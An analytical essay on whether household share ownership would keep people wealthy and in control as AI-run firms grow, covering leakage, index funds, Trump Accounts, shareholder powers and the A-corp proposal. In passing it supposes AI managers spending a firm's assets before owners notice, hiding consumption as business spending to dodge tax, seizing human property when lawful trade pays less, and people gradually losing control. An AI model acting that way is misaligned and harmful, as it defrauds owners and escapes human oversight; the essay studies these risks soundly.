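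In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's $56 billion pay award at Tesla in a lawsuit brought by an investor who owned nine shares, though a higher court later restored it. SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. A 2025 Texas law lets listed companies set a minimum stake, which can be as high as 3 percent of the stock, for shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf. At SpaceX's value of $2 trillion, a 3 percent stake would be worth $60 billion.

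Becht's remaining remedy is to refuse to hold such companies. That conflicts with how many pension funds invest, because they compare their results with an index and buy most of what is in it. He checked whether SpaceX would enter the indexes that seven large funds follow.

| Fund | Would SpaceX enter its index? |
|---|---|
| Japan's GPIF and South Korea's NPS | Yes, with certainty |
| Norway's oil fund, CalPERS and CalSTRS (California's teachers) | Yes, but each has a formal policy for excluding companies |
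| Sweden's AP7 | Yes, but since December 2025 it has excluded some companies because of risk |
| Denmark's AkademikerPension | The fund refused to buy |

AkademikerPension, which invests for university graduates, turned down SpaceX's share sale in May 2026 because of the company's governance and the share price. The decision kept its members' money out of a company they could not influence, but it put almost no pressure on Musk. Index providers counted less than $100 billion of SpaceX's value, under a thousandth of the world's listed shares. The fund has about $21 billion, so a stake in proportion to the index would have been less than $21 million, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised.

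Index providers could do much more, since funds worth about $800 billion follow the Nasdaq 100 alone. Becht cites research by Becker, Fahlenbrach and Mahdikhani which found that index investors held 16.9 percent of the world's stock market value in 2023, up from 3.5 percent in 2004. If a provider refused to admit companies whose shares carry unequal voting rights, those shares would be harder to sell. In 2017, after the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares to the public, S&P barred such companies from joining the S&P 500. It dropped the ban in 2023.

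Becht also gives the usual defence of index providers, that investors who dislike an index can choose another. Large asset owners can even commission their own. But the technician can only choose among the funds in her employer's plan. An S&P 500 fund would keep her out of SpaceX for a year, but it would still hold Meta and Alphabet.

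## Whether households would keep their share if AI-run firms grew faster

The fourth premise is that households keep their share of ownership even if AI-run firms build up capital faster than households do. A company's capital belongs to its shareholders, so when a company that households own outright grows, their wealth grows by the same amount. If an AI-run firm turns $100 of equipment into $130 in a year, its owners are $30 richer, even if no one understands how the firm did it. Households fall behind only through leakage, the part of newly created wealth that goes to anyone other than existing household owners.

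### Where the wealth could go instead

Some new wealth appears in firms that savers' funds do not hold, as most of Anthropic's early gain did. Companies that the funds do hold can also give new shares to other people. Suppose a company with 100 million shares gives 3 million new ones to its founder. The original shares now make up about 97 percent of the company, and their holders have received nothing in return. If the company had sold the new shares at their full value, the existing shareholders would own a smaller part of a richer company and would have lost nothing. Paying staff in shares takes wealth from existing shareholders only if the shares are worth more than the work.

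Savers who sell shares to cover living expenses give up any later growth in those shares. If a retired nurse sells to a young teacher, households as a group own the same amount, but they own less if she sells to a company controlled by its founder. Unequal saving and unequal returns also shift ownership from some households to others, so most families could end up with a smaller portion even if households as a group kept their full share.

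Finally, a firm or an AI system might own itself, so that no person had a claim on what it earned. Unlike wealth that goes to founders, which still belongs to people, this wealth would reach people only if the firm or system bought something from them or a government taxed it.

### How fast a share shrinks

If households lose a fraction ℓ of their share of all capital in each round, they have (1 − ℓ)ⁿ of their original share after n rounds. A round might be a year or the lifetime of a generation of companies. Their share halves in about 69 rounds if they lose 1 percent of it per round, and in about 14 if they lose 5 percent.

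That formula applies the leak to everything households own. If the leak takes only a part of the new wealth that their capital produces, as the definition says, the loss is slower. Household wealth then grows at (1 − ℓ) times the rate of the whole, and when total capital has multiplied by G, the households' share is

share = G^(−ℓ)

This assumes that households owned everything at the start and that both they and the new owners reinvest all they gain.

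| Part of new wealth that leaks | Doublings of total capital before households are down to half | Household share once capital has grown a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 95% |
| 5% | 20 | 79% |
| 20% | 5 | 40% |
| 50% | 2 | 10% |

A small leak therefore hardly matters on any timescale that people plan for, while a large one would displace households within a few doublings.

Suppose instead that AI systems already hold 1 percent of all capital, and that their capital grows 10 percentage points a year faster than household capital, compounded continuously. Their share would reach half in about 46 years. After 23 years it would still be only 9 percent, so the change would look minor for a long time. If the gap were 30 points, their share would reach half in about 15 years.

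The gap in these calculations is between the wealth of two groups of owners, and it can grow even if both earn the same return. Suppose households and AI systems each earn 20 percent a year, but the AI systems reinvest all of it and households spend half. Household capital then grows 10 points more slowly, and after 46 years households own half of everything. By then their wealth and annual spending are both 99 times what they were at the start. Households have lost nothing on the weak reading of the ownership claim, that ownership gives people income, but they have lost half of their say on the strong reading, that ownership directs companies.

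### Living on a fund

Most people could not reinvest half of their returns if their wages stopped. Suppose a worker with $200,000 in an index fund, twice the technician's savings, loses a job that paid $40,000 a year and withdraws that amount from the fund each year instead. If the fund earns 7 percent, it is worth $174,000 after a year and $14,000 after six years, and it runs out in the seventh. If it earns 20 percent, the return covers the $40,000 and she can withdraw it indefinitely.

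Households would be safe only if returns rose before wages fell, or if they had spare savings to live on until then. Suppose a worker loses her job three years before the boom reaches her fund. By the time returns rise to 20 percent, she has drawn the fund down to about $116,000, and withdrawing $40,000 a year then empties it in less than five years.

Even in the good case, her fund stays at $200,000, while everyone who reinvests a 20 percent return has 38 times their starting capital after 20 years. Her share of the total falls to a thirty-eighth of what it was. She is as comfortable as before if the things she buys have not become more expensive. Land might become more expensive, because richer people would be bidding for it.

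American shares have returned roughly 10 percent a year before inflation over the past century, so 20 percent is a strong assumption. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent once machines can do all work. But they point out that share prices might fall while index fund dividends rose. That would hurt savers who had to sell shares to live, but matter much less to those who could live on the dividends.

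### What happened to the landowners

Beren Millidge argued in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that households would lose their share even if the change were slow and peaceful and people owned everything at the start. He compares them with the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held almost all the capital in most societies and ran their politics. Canals, railways and factories needed enormous investment, which should have favoured those who already had capital, but within one or two hundred years landowners had lost most of their importance.

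One of his reasons is that the form of capital changed. To keep up, landowners had to sell or mortgage land and buy into businesses they did not understand. Savers who own company shares are better placed, because the company makes the change for them. Alphabet, for example, can spend its search profits on data centres without its shareholders having to do anything. Homeowners are closer to the landowners' position. Trammell and Patel estimate that the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and they think an ordinary house is almost uniquely unsuited to gain from automation.

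Millidge also argues that nobody can buy a share of the whole economy. Most growth in an industrial revolution comes from new firms, and many of these need little outside money because they can use the profits from one mill to build the next. Many internet companies also needed little outside money, but AI developers have so far needed huge sums from investors, who received shares in return. Smaller firms that rent AI systems and sell services might need much less, and if so, more of the gain would stay with their founders.

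His third reason is that landlords knew less than mill owners about what the land could earn. When a field's yield was predictable, a landlord could charge almost everything the tenant produced beyond what she needed to live. Suppose the surplus and the rent are both $100. A mill owner could make $1,000 on the same field, but the landlord, who knows only farming, asks for $150, and the mill owner keeps $850. To capture the whole gain, the landlord would have to know what the land was worth to each tenant and charge each a different price. Millidge thinks AI systems would similarly know more about their prospects than the people who finance them, and would build up their own capital from the gains their financiers failed to capture.

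The argument works well against landlords and lenders because they receive a fixed payment. Shareholders receive what is left over, so they gain if the mill does better than they expected. A founder's knowledge matters mainly when the founder and investors divide the shares, because a founder who understands the project better can hold out for more. An AI system could do the same only if it could hold shares.

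Millidge concludes from these leaks that the original owners' share must dwindle, because even a 1 percent leak per round compounds. He guesses, without offering a measurement, that existing owners now capture less than half of the value of new growth. In the table above, a 50 percent leak leaves households with a tenth of all capital after a hundredfold expansion. But in today's economy, the leak he describes goes to people who become new owners, such as founders.

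The decline of landowners supports a narrower conclusion than the one he draws from it. Everyone who gained from that decline was human, so the example shows that the owners of old capital can lose to the owners of new capital. Taxes contributed to the decline as well as markets. Britain's estate duty, which began in 1894, reached 40 percent on the largest estates by 1919, which is evidence that voters can reduce owners' wealth. Some landowners did very well, including the Duke of Bridgewater, whose canal carried coal from his own mines to Manchester.

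Millidge thinks people could become much richer even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero over decades or centuries, and that governments would probably pass some of the surplus on to them. He proposes preventing AI systems that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs without human direction. He sees little direct economic incentive to build such systems when obedient ones are available, though he worries that firms will gradually grant AI more autonomy. If he is right about the incentive, most of the share households lost would go to other people rather than to machines.

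### Whether AI systems would have anything to save

Tom Davidson's main economic objection to Kulveit and colleagues, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes, concerns who will own the machines. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but he sees no reason why competition would make AIs the owners. He argues that an owner can compete by letting her AI systems earn as much as possible for her without supervision, giving up the decisions but keeping the profits.

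Davidson adds that AI systems might earn little even if they were paid. Suppose an AI worker is paid $10 an hour and its computing power costs $4. The $6 margin is a reason to run more copies, which compete for the same work until pay falls towards $4. The AI systems then spend everything they earn to keep running and have nothing to invest. Economists call this a Malthusian process, after Thomas Malthus, who thought that population growth would keep human wages near subsistence.

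If AI systems did earn more than that, Davidson thinks governments could tax their income at over 50 percent and give the money to people. In the leakage model, such a tax would greatly limit AI systems' share of capital. Suppose half of all new wealth from household capital leaks to AI systems, which reinvest everything they have left after tax. Without a tax, their share approaches 100 percent. With a 50 percent tax on all their income, which people receive and invest, it never rises above a third. If the leak is 5 percent, the tax holds their share below 5 percent. The tax has to be collected every year, though, and people have to invest the proceeds. To ensure this, Davidson suggests a law that would give everyone some capital, require them to keep it in the market and let them spend only the return.

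One commenter objected that, by the logic of the wage argument, companies could never grow, because competition would push their revenue down to their costs. In fact, some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain lasting advantages of scale. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably not fall to running costs, but he expected them to come close. He also found it plausible that AI systems could disguise their own consumption as business spending, which would help them avoid tax.

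David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. Another commenter replied that the same rules would exclude AI systems at least as firmly, so the restriction favours wealthy people over other people without helping AI systems. Davidson agreed. He expects a few people to end up with much more economic power, and disputes only the claim that humanity as a whole would lose it.

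That is a poor defence of the ownership claim, which is about ordinary savers. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people might own the capital that replaces wages.

### Concentration among the richest people

Trammell and Patel continue from where Davidson stops, assuming that people will own the capital and asking which people. Their title, *Capital in the 22nd Century*, refers to a 2013 book by the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns less, while workers become relatively scarcer and earn more. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that, at least in the American economy, machines have not replaced workers well enough to break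 this pattern.

If robots could do everything workers do, an extra robot would stay useful however many there were, because it would not need an extra worker. The share of income going to owners would rise towards 100 percent, and income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest that it might settle at around 0.95 in a fully automated economy, provided that everyone has the same tax rate, saving rate and return, and suffers no sudden losses.

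They expect wealth inequality to rise further, because the wealthy will probably go on saving more and earning more. Suppose one family has $200,000, earns 20 percent a year and spends the whole return. Another has $20 million, earns the same 20 percent and spends a quarter of the return. The second family begins 100 times as rich and, through its extra saving alone, is more than 1,600 times as rich after 20 years. The gap would be wider if the second family also earned higher returns from private companies that the first could not invest in.

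New entrepreneurs have regularly displaced old fortunes, and Millidge's argument relies on this continuing. Trammell and Patel think it would stop once AI systems start the new companies, because an AI entrepreneur is itself property and its earnings belong to its owner. The two essays reach opposite conclusions largely because Millidge imagines AI entrepreneurs that keep what they make. Trammell and Patel have the stronger argument under present arrangements, in which companies own and rent out AI systems, but it depends on the law continuing to treat AI systems as property.

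In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander considers a milder scenario, in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays fixed. The bottom half of American households would then keep about 1 percent of the stock for ever. He lists several things that could change the distribution. Rich people may divide their fortunes among many heirs. Voters who tolerate billionaires because capitalism produces growth may feel less generous towards people who no longer contribute anything, and he thinks heavy taxes on wealth quite likely. Very high returns would also reward anyone who saved early. If money grew a thousandfold in a year, a person who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later.

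In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) disputes that labour's share of income will fall to nothing. That would happen only if machines matched people at every task or if capital grew for ever. For capital to keep growing, each new machine has to earn enough to cover its loss of value and pay savers a return for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3 to 5 percent a year. AI hardware may lose 30 percent of its value annually as better models appear. A $100,000 rack of chips would then have to earn at least $33,000 a year, and so would every later rack, however many already existed. Rapid progress makes it easier for machines to replace workers but also makes the machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks capital's share might well rise to 60 or 70 percent and stop there.

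Albrecht also objects to the tax on capital that Trammell and Patel recommend. If savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the government takes half of the return, nobody will build anything that earns less than 8 percent. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, and their wages fall. Albrecht also points out that capital has to multiply and move easily for the essay's inequality spiral to happen, but has to stay where it is for the tax to reach its owners. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that owners could move capital abroad, and more quickly if it grows faster, so they call for international coordination. Albrecht replies that savers everywhere could still respond by saving less.

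His tax argument is strongest while many people still live on wages. It is weaker in a fully automated economy, where nobody has a wage to lose, although slower growth would still leave less to share out. Even if his doubts about the endpoint are right, ordinary savers could lose much of their share of income. Suppose the bottom 90 percent of households earn half of all pay and own 13 percent of capital, the share of stock they hold outside workplace plans. If capital's share of income rises from 40 to 70 percent, their share of income falls from about 35 to 24 percent, even though labour still receives 30 percent.

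### Children's accounts

Governments can widen ownership by giving people capital early in life. The United States began doing this on 4 July 2026 with Trump Accounts, which hold investments for children until they turn 18. Citizens born between 2025 and 2028 can receive $1,000 from the government. By law, the money goes into funds that track American share indexes and charge no more than 0.1 percent a year (Sahadi and Towfighi, 2026, *Trump rings opening bell to mark first day of trading*).

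At a 7 percent annual return, $1,000 deposited at birth grows to about $3,400 by age 18, and drawing 4 percent a year from that would bring in $135. At 20 percent, it grows to about $26,600, and the returns would pay $5,300 a year indefinitely. Providing $40,000 a year for life from age 18, if the full return were spent each year, would take a deposit at birth of about $7,500 at 20 percent or $169,000 at 7 percent. An AI boom would make even small deposits worthwhile, but only for people who already had them when it began.

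The accounts could also widen the gap in saving, since families may add up to $5,000 a year. A family that added the full $5,000 every year for 18 years would have about $170,000 at a 7 percent annual return, roughly 50 times what the government's $1,000 would become by itself. Axios' *Trump Accounts are about to launch. Here's what we know* (2026) reports that some supporters worried about this. The Treasury responded that 86 percent of the accounts opened by June belonged to families earning less than $200,000, but most American families earn less than that.

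Automatic enrolment began on 1 October and raised the number of accounts to nearly 70 million. Parents must still claim an account before they can add money, and must separately request the $1,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Accounts Draw $1B From Families and Friends* (2026). Jin Huang, who studies such programmes at Washington University in St. Louis, told the Los Angeles Times (*Trump Accounts*, 2026) that each of these steps will reduce participation, particularly among low-income families.

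In November, the programme reported more than $9 billion in deposits and commitments, including over $1 billion contributed by friends and family. It did not say how much of the rest had reached the accounts. Even the full amount is less than 0.02 percent of the stock that American households own, or about $67 per household.

The default investment in Trump Accounts is an S&P 500 fund, and the four alternatives listed in U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Investment Lineup for Trump Accounts* also hold only listed American shares, so these funds give children no share of gains in private companies. Donors can now add shares in a single company, and SpaceX and Elon Musk have each promised one SpaceX share to every active account. The two shares were worth about $254 in total at the time of the pledge, and families cannot sell them for five years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk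 Pledges SpaceX Shares To Every Active Trump Account*. Children receive the shares only after SpaceX has listed at more than a trillion dollars, so they get none of its earlier growth.

### Public funds that take shares

A government can also take shares from companies directly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once proposed that companies above a certain size pay 2.5 percent of their market value each year into a national fund, in shares, according to Gardels in *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. This would deliberately shift ownership from existing shareholders to the public. A fund that took 2.5 percent of the shares it did not already own each year, and never sold any, would own about 22 percent of the companies after ten years and half after about 27 years.

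If such a levy applied to all the stock that American households own, the first year's payment would be roughly $10,000 per household, more than the average household in the bottom half now owns outside workplace plans. If the law included private companies, the levy would also cover new companies as soon as they were large enough, whether or not an index had admitted them. Albrecht's objection applies here as well. A levy of 2.5 percent takes more than a third of a 7 percent return, which might discourage a good deal of investment. It takes only an eighth of a 20 percent return, so it would do the least damage in the boom for which people want it.

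Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a single large transfer that would give the public a 50 percent stake in the major AI companies. The stake would be worth about $7 trillion, or about $52,000 per household. Cameron (2026) objects in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that AI companies, unlike the oil fields behind funds like Norway's, can leave the country. Gardels doubts that they would leave, because their alternatives are China and a Europe he considers hostile to technology.

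Companies have offered smaller amounts themselves. In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. If its board agrees, it would add another 2 percent for each 50 percent rise in the company's value above a starting point it had not yet disclosed. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, Anthropic would own the fund outright, and the money could go to charities, to research on jobs or directly to groups of people. Citizens would have no enforceable claim on it.

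Most of these plans would help only people who live where the companies are. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* suggests that Britain could charge AI companies for what it supplies to them, such as grid connections, public data and research money, and invest the proceeds for its citizens. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has asked two ministries to study an AI wealth fund that might pay dividends to Malaysians, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. His government has not said how it would finance the fund. It cannot make American companies hand over shares, as Congress could, so it would have to buy them or tax those companies' business in Malaysia.

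## Whether shareholders could still direct AI-run firms

Even if leakage were negligible and households kept every share they own, how much those shares helped them would depend on four powers. A shareholder can receive payments from the company, vote, sell her shares, and join other shareholders to replace the managers or wind the company up. Winding up a company means closing it, selling what it owns and dividing the money left after its debts are paid.

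These powers developed to control human executives, who think about as fast as the people supervising them. The managers of an AI-run firm might do a month's planning in an afternoon, using reasoning that few shareholders could follow.

### The four powers

In American law a company's board decides whether to pay a dividend, and courts rarely overrule it. In a well-known exception in 1919, Michigan's highest court made the Ford Motor Company pay its shareholders about $19 million after Henry Ford had said openly that he wanted to use the profits to cut car prices and employ more people. Shareholders would find it much harder to challenge AI managers who gave only business reasons for reinvesting. They can easily check whether a dividend has arrived, but it is harder for them to judge whether a plan to reinvest the money is good, because the managers know far more about it.

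Voting suffers most from the difference in speed, because if AI managers work 100 times as fast as human executives, they can make a century's worth of decisions between annual meetings. Shareholders would do better to vote on standing rules, such as a limit on how much profit the firm may keep, but in Delaware only the board can propose changes to a company's charter. AI representatives could read every proposal for savers, but they would still depend on information from the firm. Some investors have already given up control over the firm they fund. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, observe that at OpenAI and Anthropic investors supply the money while self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to sacrifice.

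Shareholders can sell at any speed and without the managers' cooperation, but they need a buyer, who then has the same weak powers. If selling lowers the share price, that worries managers who are paid in shares or need to raise money. An AI-run firm that funds its growth from profits may have no such managers.

AI managers might be easier to replace than human managers are now. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) notes that Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons, so a human board could dismiss an AI manager. The board would owe no severance pay, and it could first have a rival system make the same decisions for a month and compare the results. But the outgoing system might control the accounts and contracts, and the board would be judging it partly on information the system itself had prepared. If no person could run the firm, the board could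 only replace one AI system with another.

Winding up the firm is the crudest power shareholders have, and the one that requires the least understanding from them. In Delaware it normally takes a board resolution and a majority of the shares. Suppose a share is worth $100 if the firm carries on and eventually pays out its profits, and $60 if it closes and sells its assets. Shareholders who trust the managers would expect to lose $40 a share by closing the firm, while those who expect never to receive anything would gain $60. The threat of closure therefore becomes more believable the less the firm pays out, provided the shareholders can organise a majority and a human board will put closure to a vote.

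### A firm that sells only to other AI-run firms

AI systems could manage a listed company that makes parts for data centres, sells only to AI-run firms and reinvests all its profits at 20 percent a year. If the hospital technician's index fund held $100 of its shares for her, they would be worth about $3,800 after 20 years. But she would have received no money from the company, and it would never have made anything that a person uses.

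Whether she is better off depends on what she can exchange the shares for.

| What happens to her shares | Does it meet a human need? |
|---|---|
| The company keeps reinvesting and the price rises | Not yet |
| The company pays a dividend, and she buys groceries with it | Yes |
| She sells to a baker who has saved some money, and buys groceries | Yes, but the baker now has to wait |
| She sells to an AI-run firm for money, and buys groceries | Yes |
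| She swaps them for shares in a similar company | No |

If the company paid out 5 percent of its value, she would get about $190. Even a supermarket run by AI systems would accept the money, because it could use dollars to buy what it needs. The company's profits would help to feed her even though it makes no food. The weak reading of the ownership claim requires only a payout or a sale of shares, and somebody willing to make goods for people in exchange for money.

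One person may be able to sell shares at a price that everyone selling together could not get. Suppose 100 households each hold $3,800 of these shares and all want to sell at once. If the only buyers are bakers offering $10,000 worth of bread, the households get $10,000 of bread for shares with a paper value of $380,000. For the whole group to live on its wealth, companies have to move land, energy and machines into making things that people use, and that takes time.

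Reinvesting for decades is not in itself a sign that anything has gone wrong. If a company will pay an amount X in T years, and investors could earn a return r elsewhere, the right to that payment is worth

price today = X / (1 + r)^T

At a 20 percent annual return, $100 grows to about $3,800 in 20 years and $147,000 in 40, so either payout is worth about $100 now. Shareholders lose nothing by waiting, as long as the company earns as much as they could elsewhere. A company that never pays out leaves them with nothing, yet for its first 40 years its accounts would look the same as those of a company that pays in full in year 40.

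Buyers would have to guess which kind of company they were dealing with. If they thought there was a 3 percent chance each year that shareholders would lose their claim for good, a payout 20 years away that would otherwise be worth $100 today would be worth $54, and one 40 years away about $30. The technician could still sell, but she would get less because of a loss that might never happen.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

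Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose out. In relative disempowerment, people's share of the economy and their influence over it shrink, though they may become richer. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues describe how the first could lead to the second as more of the economy serves AI systems, which compete with people for scarce resources and push up prices.

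A hypothetical retired man lives on $40,000 a year from a fund. In both futures below, total output has grown fiftyfold and his income has doubled.

| | Now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from the fund | $40,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Rent | $12,000 | $12,000 | $72,000 |
| Food and energy | $8,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 |
| Everything else | $20,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
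| Left over | $0 | $40,000 | −$18,000 |

In the middle column, he lives better than before, but his share of total income is a twenty-fifth of what it was, so companies have less reason to care what he buys. In the last column, manufactured goods and services are 90 percent cheaper, but he still can't afford them because data centres and factories have bid up the price of land and energy.

The reason his income has only doubled matters. If the man started with $1 million in the fund and still owned the same fraction of an economy fifty times larger, his holding might be worth about $50 million. He could then easily cover the $18,000 by selling a few shares each year. People like him would face absolute disempowerment only if they had already lost most of their shares or could not sell them for much. People without a fund would face it much sooner.

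One of the paper's authors has compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a city, some of them with human agents who faithfully represent them. As companies and governments bid more and more for the land, even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The comparison assumes that the agents cannot make money as well as humans who work for themselves. He invited readers to point out where it fails, and one place is the index fund. Its holders own part of the companies that are bidding for the land, so an investor whose fund keeps up with rents doesn't have to sell.

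David Duvenaud, another co-author, told Wilbin in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. He too named competition for resources as a cause. He estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

### Whether owners would step in

In online discussions that several of the paper's authors joined, critics doubted that shareholders would let this happen. One argued that for-profit companies exist to benefit their shareholders, who do not benefit from being dead or powerless. He expected owners to have AI advisers that could predict the results of a proposed way of running a company. If an adviser predicted that owners would lose control, the owners would vote for something else. Each owner would do this to protect their own power, so the argument does not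 depend on owners cooperating.

A second critic pointed out that companies already work fairly well for their owners, who happily buy shares without knowing what each company does. He expected AI-run firms to pass most of their gains to shareholders, and he asked for a step-by-step explanation of how shareholders would lose their purchasing power.

One author thought the critics overestimated how much control people have even now, because chief executives and prime ministers spend much of their time serving the needs of the institutions they lead. Another said he knew very little about what the companies in his own portfolio were doing. He was more worried about competition among companies than about any single bad decision, because if one company stops doing something harmful, its rivals can carry on.

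A third author returned to the paper's argument that companies with close human oversight are too slow to compete. He imagined two teams of people and AI systems, of which only the more powerful would survive the week. Team A tells its AI systems to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its systems to do the same while keeping people in charge. He predicted that Team A would survive but its people would no longer be in charge.

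The first critic replied that the outcome need not be winner-take-all, and that B could ask for something better. Its AI systems could compete exactly as A's do and leave people to decide later what to do with the proceeds. Keeping people alive would cost little, since he estimated that feeding everyone would take about 1 percent of world output. He accepted that making the AI systems trustworthy might delay B, but he thought this would happen only once, whereas the author expected repeated delays.

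The two views lead to very different results. Suppose A grows by 20 percent a year. If B loses 10 percent of its capital at the start and then grows just as fast, it stays at 90 percent of A's size. If human control instead cuts B's growth to 10 percent a year, B is about 18 percent of A's size after 20 years. Nobody in the discussion measured either cost.

How much owners slow a company also depends on which power they use. Approving each decision takes time, while holding the final claim on profits does not. Dividends do reduce a company's growth. If a company pays out 5 percent of its value each year and so grows by 15 percent instead of 20, after 20 years it will be 43 percent of the size of a rival that started equal and paid no dividends. But its owners could have used their dividends to buy shares in the rival. The critics therefore have the better case on income, but the author has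 a strong case that shareholders would stop directing what companies do.

Owners acting together could avoid some of the pressure. A fund that holds shares in all the rival firms could ask each of them to keep people in charge. But the coal lawsuit has made large asset managers wary of making coordinated demands, and private or foreign firms could ignore them. One of the paper's authors said that even perfectly faithful AI representatives might fail to solve such coordination problems. He was not certain, and thought it depended on whether coordination gets easier or harder as everybody becomes smarter together.

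The critics did not argue that ordinary savers would keep their influence. The first said his argument should not reassure the typical person, because it showed only that some people would keep control. Davidson reached much the same conclusion in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, except for cases where AI systems pursue the wrong goals.

### Companies that nobody owns

This assumes that AI-run firms have shareholders. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a company could have none. A limited liability company (LLC) belongs to its "members" and runs according to their operating agreement. In Bayern's scheme, one person sets up an LLC, writes an agreement that the company will do whatever a piece of software decides, and then resigns as its only member. The LLC can still own property and sign contracts, but it has no human owner.

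The obvious legal obstacle is that many LLC statutes dissolve a company after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override. He has also suggested setting up two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so that both always have a member. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on the status of autonomous systems, objected that this strains the statutes, whose drafters did not have companies without people in mind. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answered that courts could not prevent such companies so easily, and that if they blocked one method, lawyers could use another.

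In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, agreed with Bayern about the law and was alarmed by it. He expected such entities to do best at crime, because they can't be imprisoned. Governments would struggle to ban them, because companies can move to a more permissive jurisdiction and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register.

No one would hold any of the four powers over a company without members, because it would have no shareholders to pay, no voters and no shares for sale. If it began with $1 million, earned 20 percent a year and reinvested everything, it would have about $1 billion after 38 years. But someone would have to give away the first million and all the profits. A founder who wants to get rich would keep the membership, so companies of this kind would probably be rare unless AI systems could use their own money to set them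 up.

### The A-corp proposal

Arbel and colleagues want the law to create a type of company, the "A-corp" (short for "algorithmic corporation"), that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. It could own property, sign contracts and appear in court in its own name. A change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested.

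In the A-corp proposed by Arbel and colleagues, the owner would give an AI manager a secure digital key, and any action taken with the key would legally count as the company's own. The manager could give other AI systems narrower permissions, such as permission to spend a limited sum. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations governed partly by software. Arbel and colleagues regard the A-corp as a modest step beyond these, but its ownership would be public.

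The design's main purpose is to identify which AI system did something and who answers for it, but it also lets owners keep the right to payment and the power to wind the company up. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disliked how the AI used the company's money might take it all as dividends and close the company. But a manager with the full key could spend the assets before the owner noticed, leaving the owner with a legal claim against a company with no assets.

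Arbel and colleagues mostly have in mind a person who puts AI agents to work. Savers would be further removed from the agents. Index funds might hold shares in thousands of companies that each owned many A-corps, and the technician would be one of millions of beneficial owners. A public register could show who these owners were, but it wouldn't give them a way to act together.

### Whether property rights would last

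Every power described so far depends on courts to enforce it. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the A-corp's proposers, have argued elsewhere that giving AI systems rights, including the right to hold property, would make people safer. They say an AI system has no reason to respect the law unless it has something a court can take away, such as assets and the ability to go on earning.

Suppose, for example, that an AI-run firm gains $5 million a year by trading lawfully with people, but could instead seize $50 million of their property once, which would permanently end that trade. At a 7 percent return, $5 million a year is worth about $71 million, so the firm gains more by respecting the law. If people have less to offer and the yearly gain falls to $2 million, that trade is worth about $29 million, and seizing the property becomes more profitable.

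Arbel and colleagues expect other firms to supply the missing deterrent. Many A-corps would profit from a stable legal system, so they would have reason to act together against one that broke the rules. If the firm in the example also gained $100 million a year from trade with other AI-run firms, it would lose that too by seizing people's property, and would end up much worse off.

This works only if the other firms care when the victims are human. Some legal systems have protected some owners while dispossessing others. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave Cherokee land to white settlers by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled that year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the state carried on, and the settlers received titles and could rely on property law in their dealings with one another.

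Shareholders could also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. A legislature might let companies issue more shares to their AI managers or, as Texas has done, make shareholder lawsuits harder to bring.

Many people worry most that AI systems with property would accumulate it. Arbel and colleagues reply that the gains from automation have to go somewhere and might otherwise go to the few companies that own the technology. They think governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. High taxes discourage work partly because people value leisure, which AI systems may not. Voters could also ban AI systems from critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of good conduct.

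The proposal has an internal difficulty. An AI manager has a stake in the law only if it can use some of the company's assets for its own goals, but the human owner is secure only if she can take those assets away. If she takes everything, the manager has nothing to lose. Arbel and colleagues suggest that an owner might pay a successful manager a kind of salary by letting it spend part of the assets as it likes. A salary of 10 percent of the gains would give the manager a reason to behave, but it would also move that share of new wealth from people to AI systems, unless the manager spent it on things that people sell.

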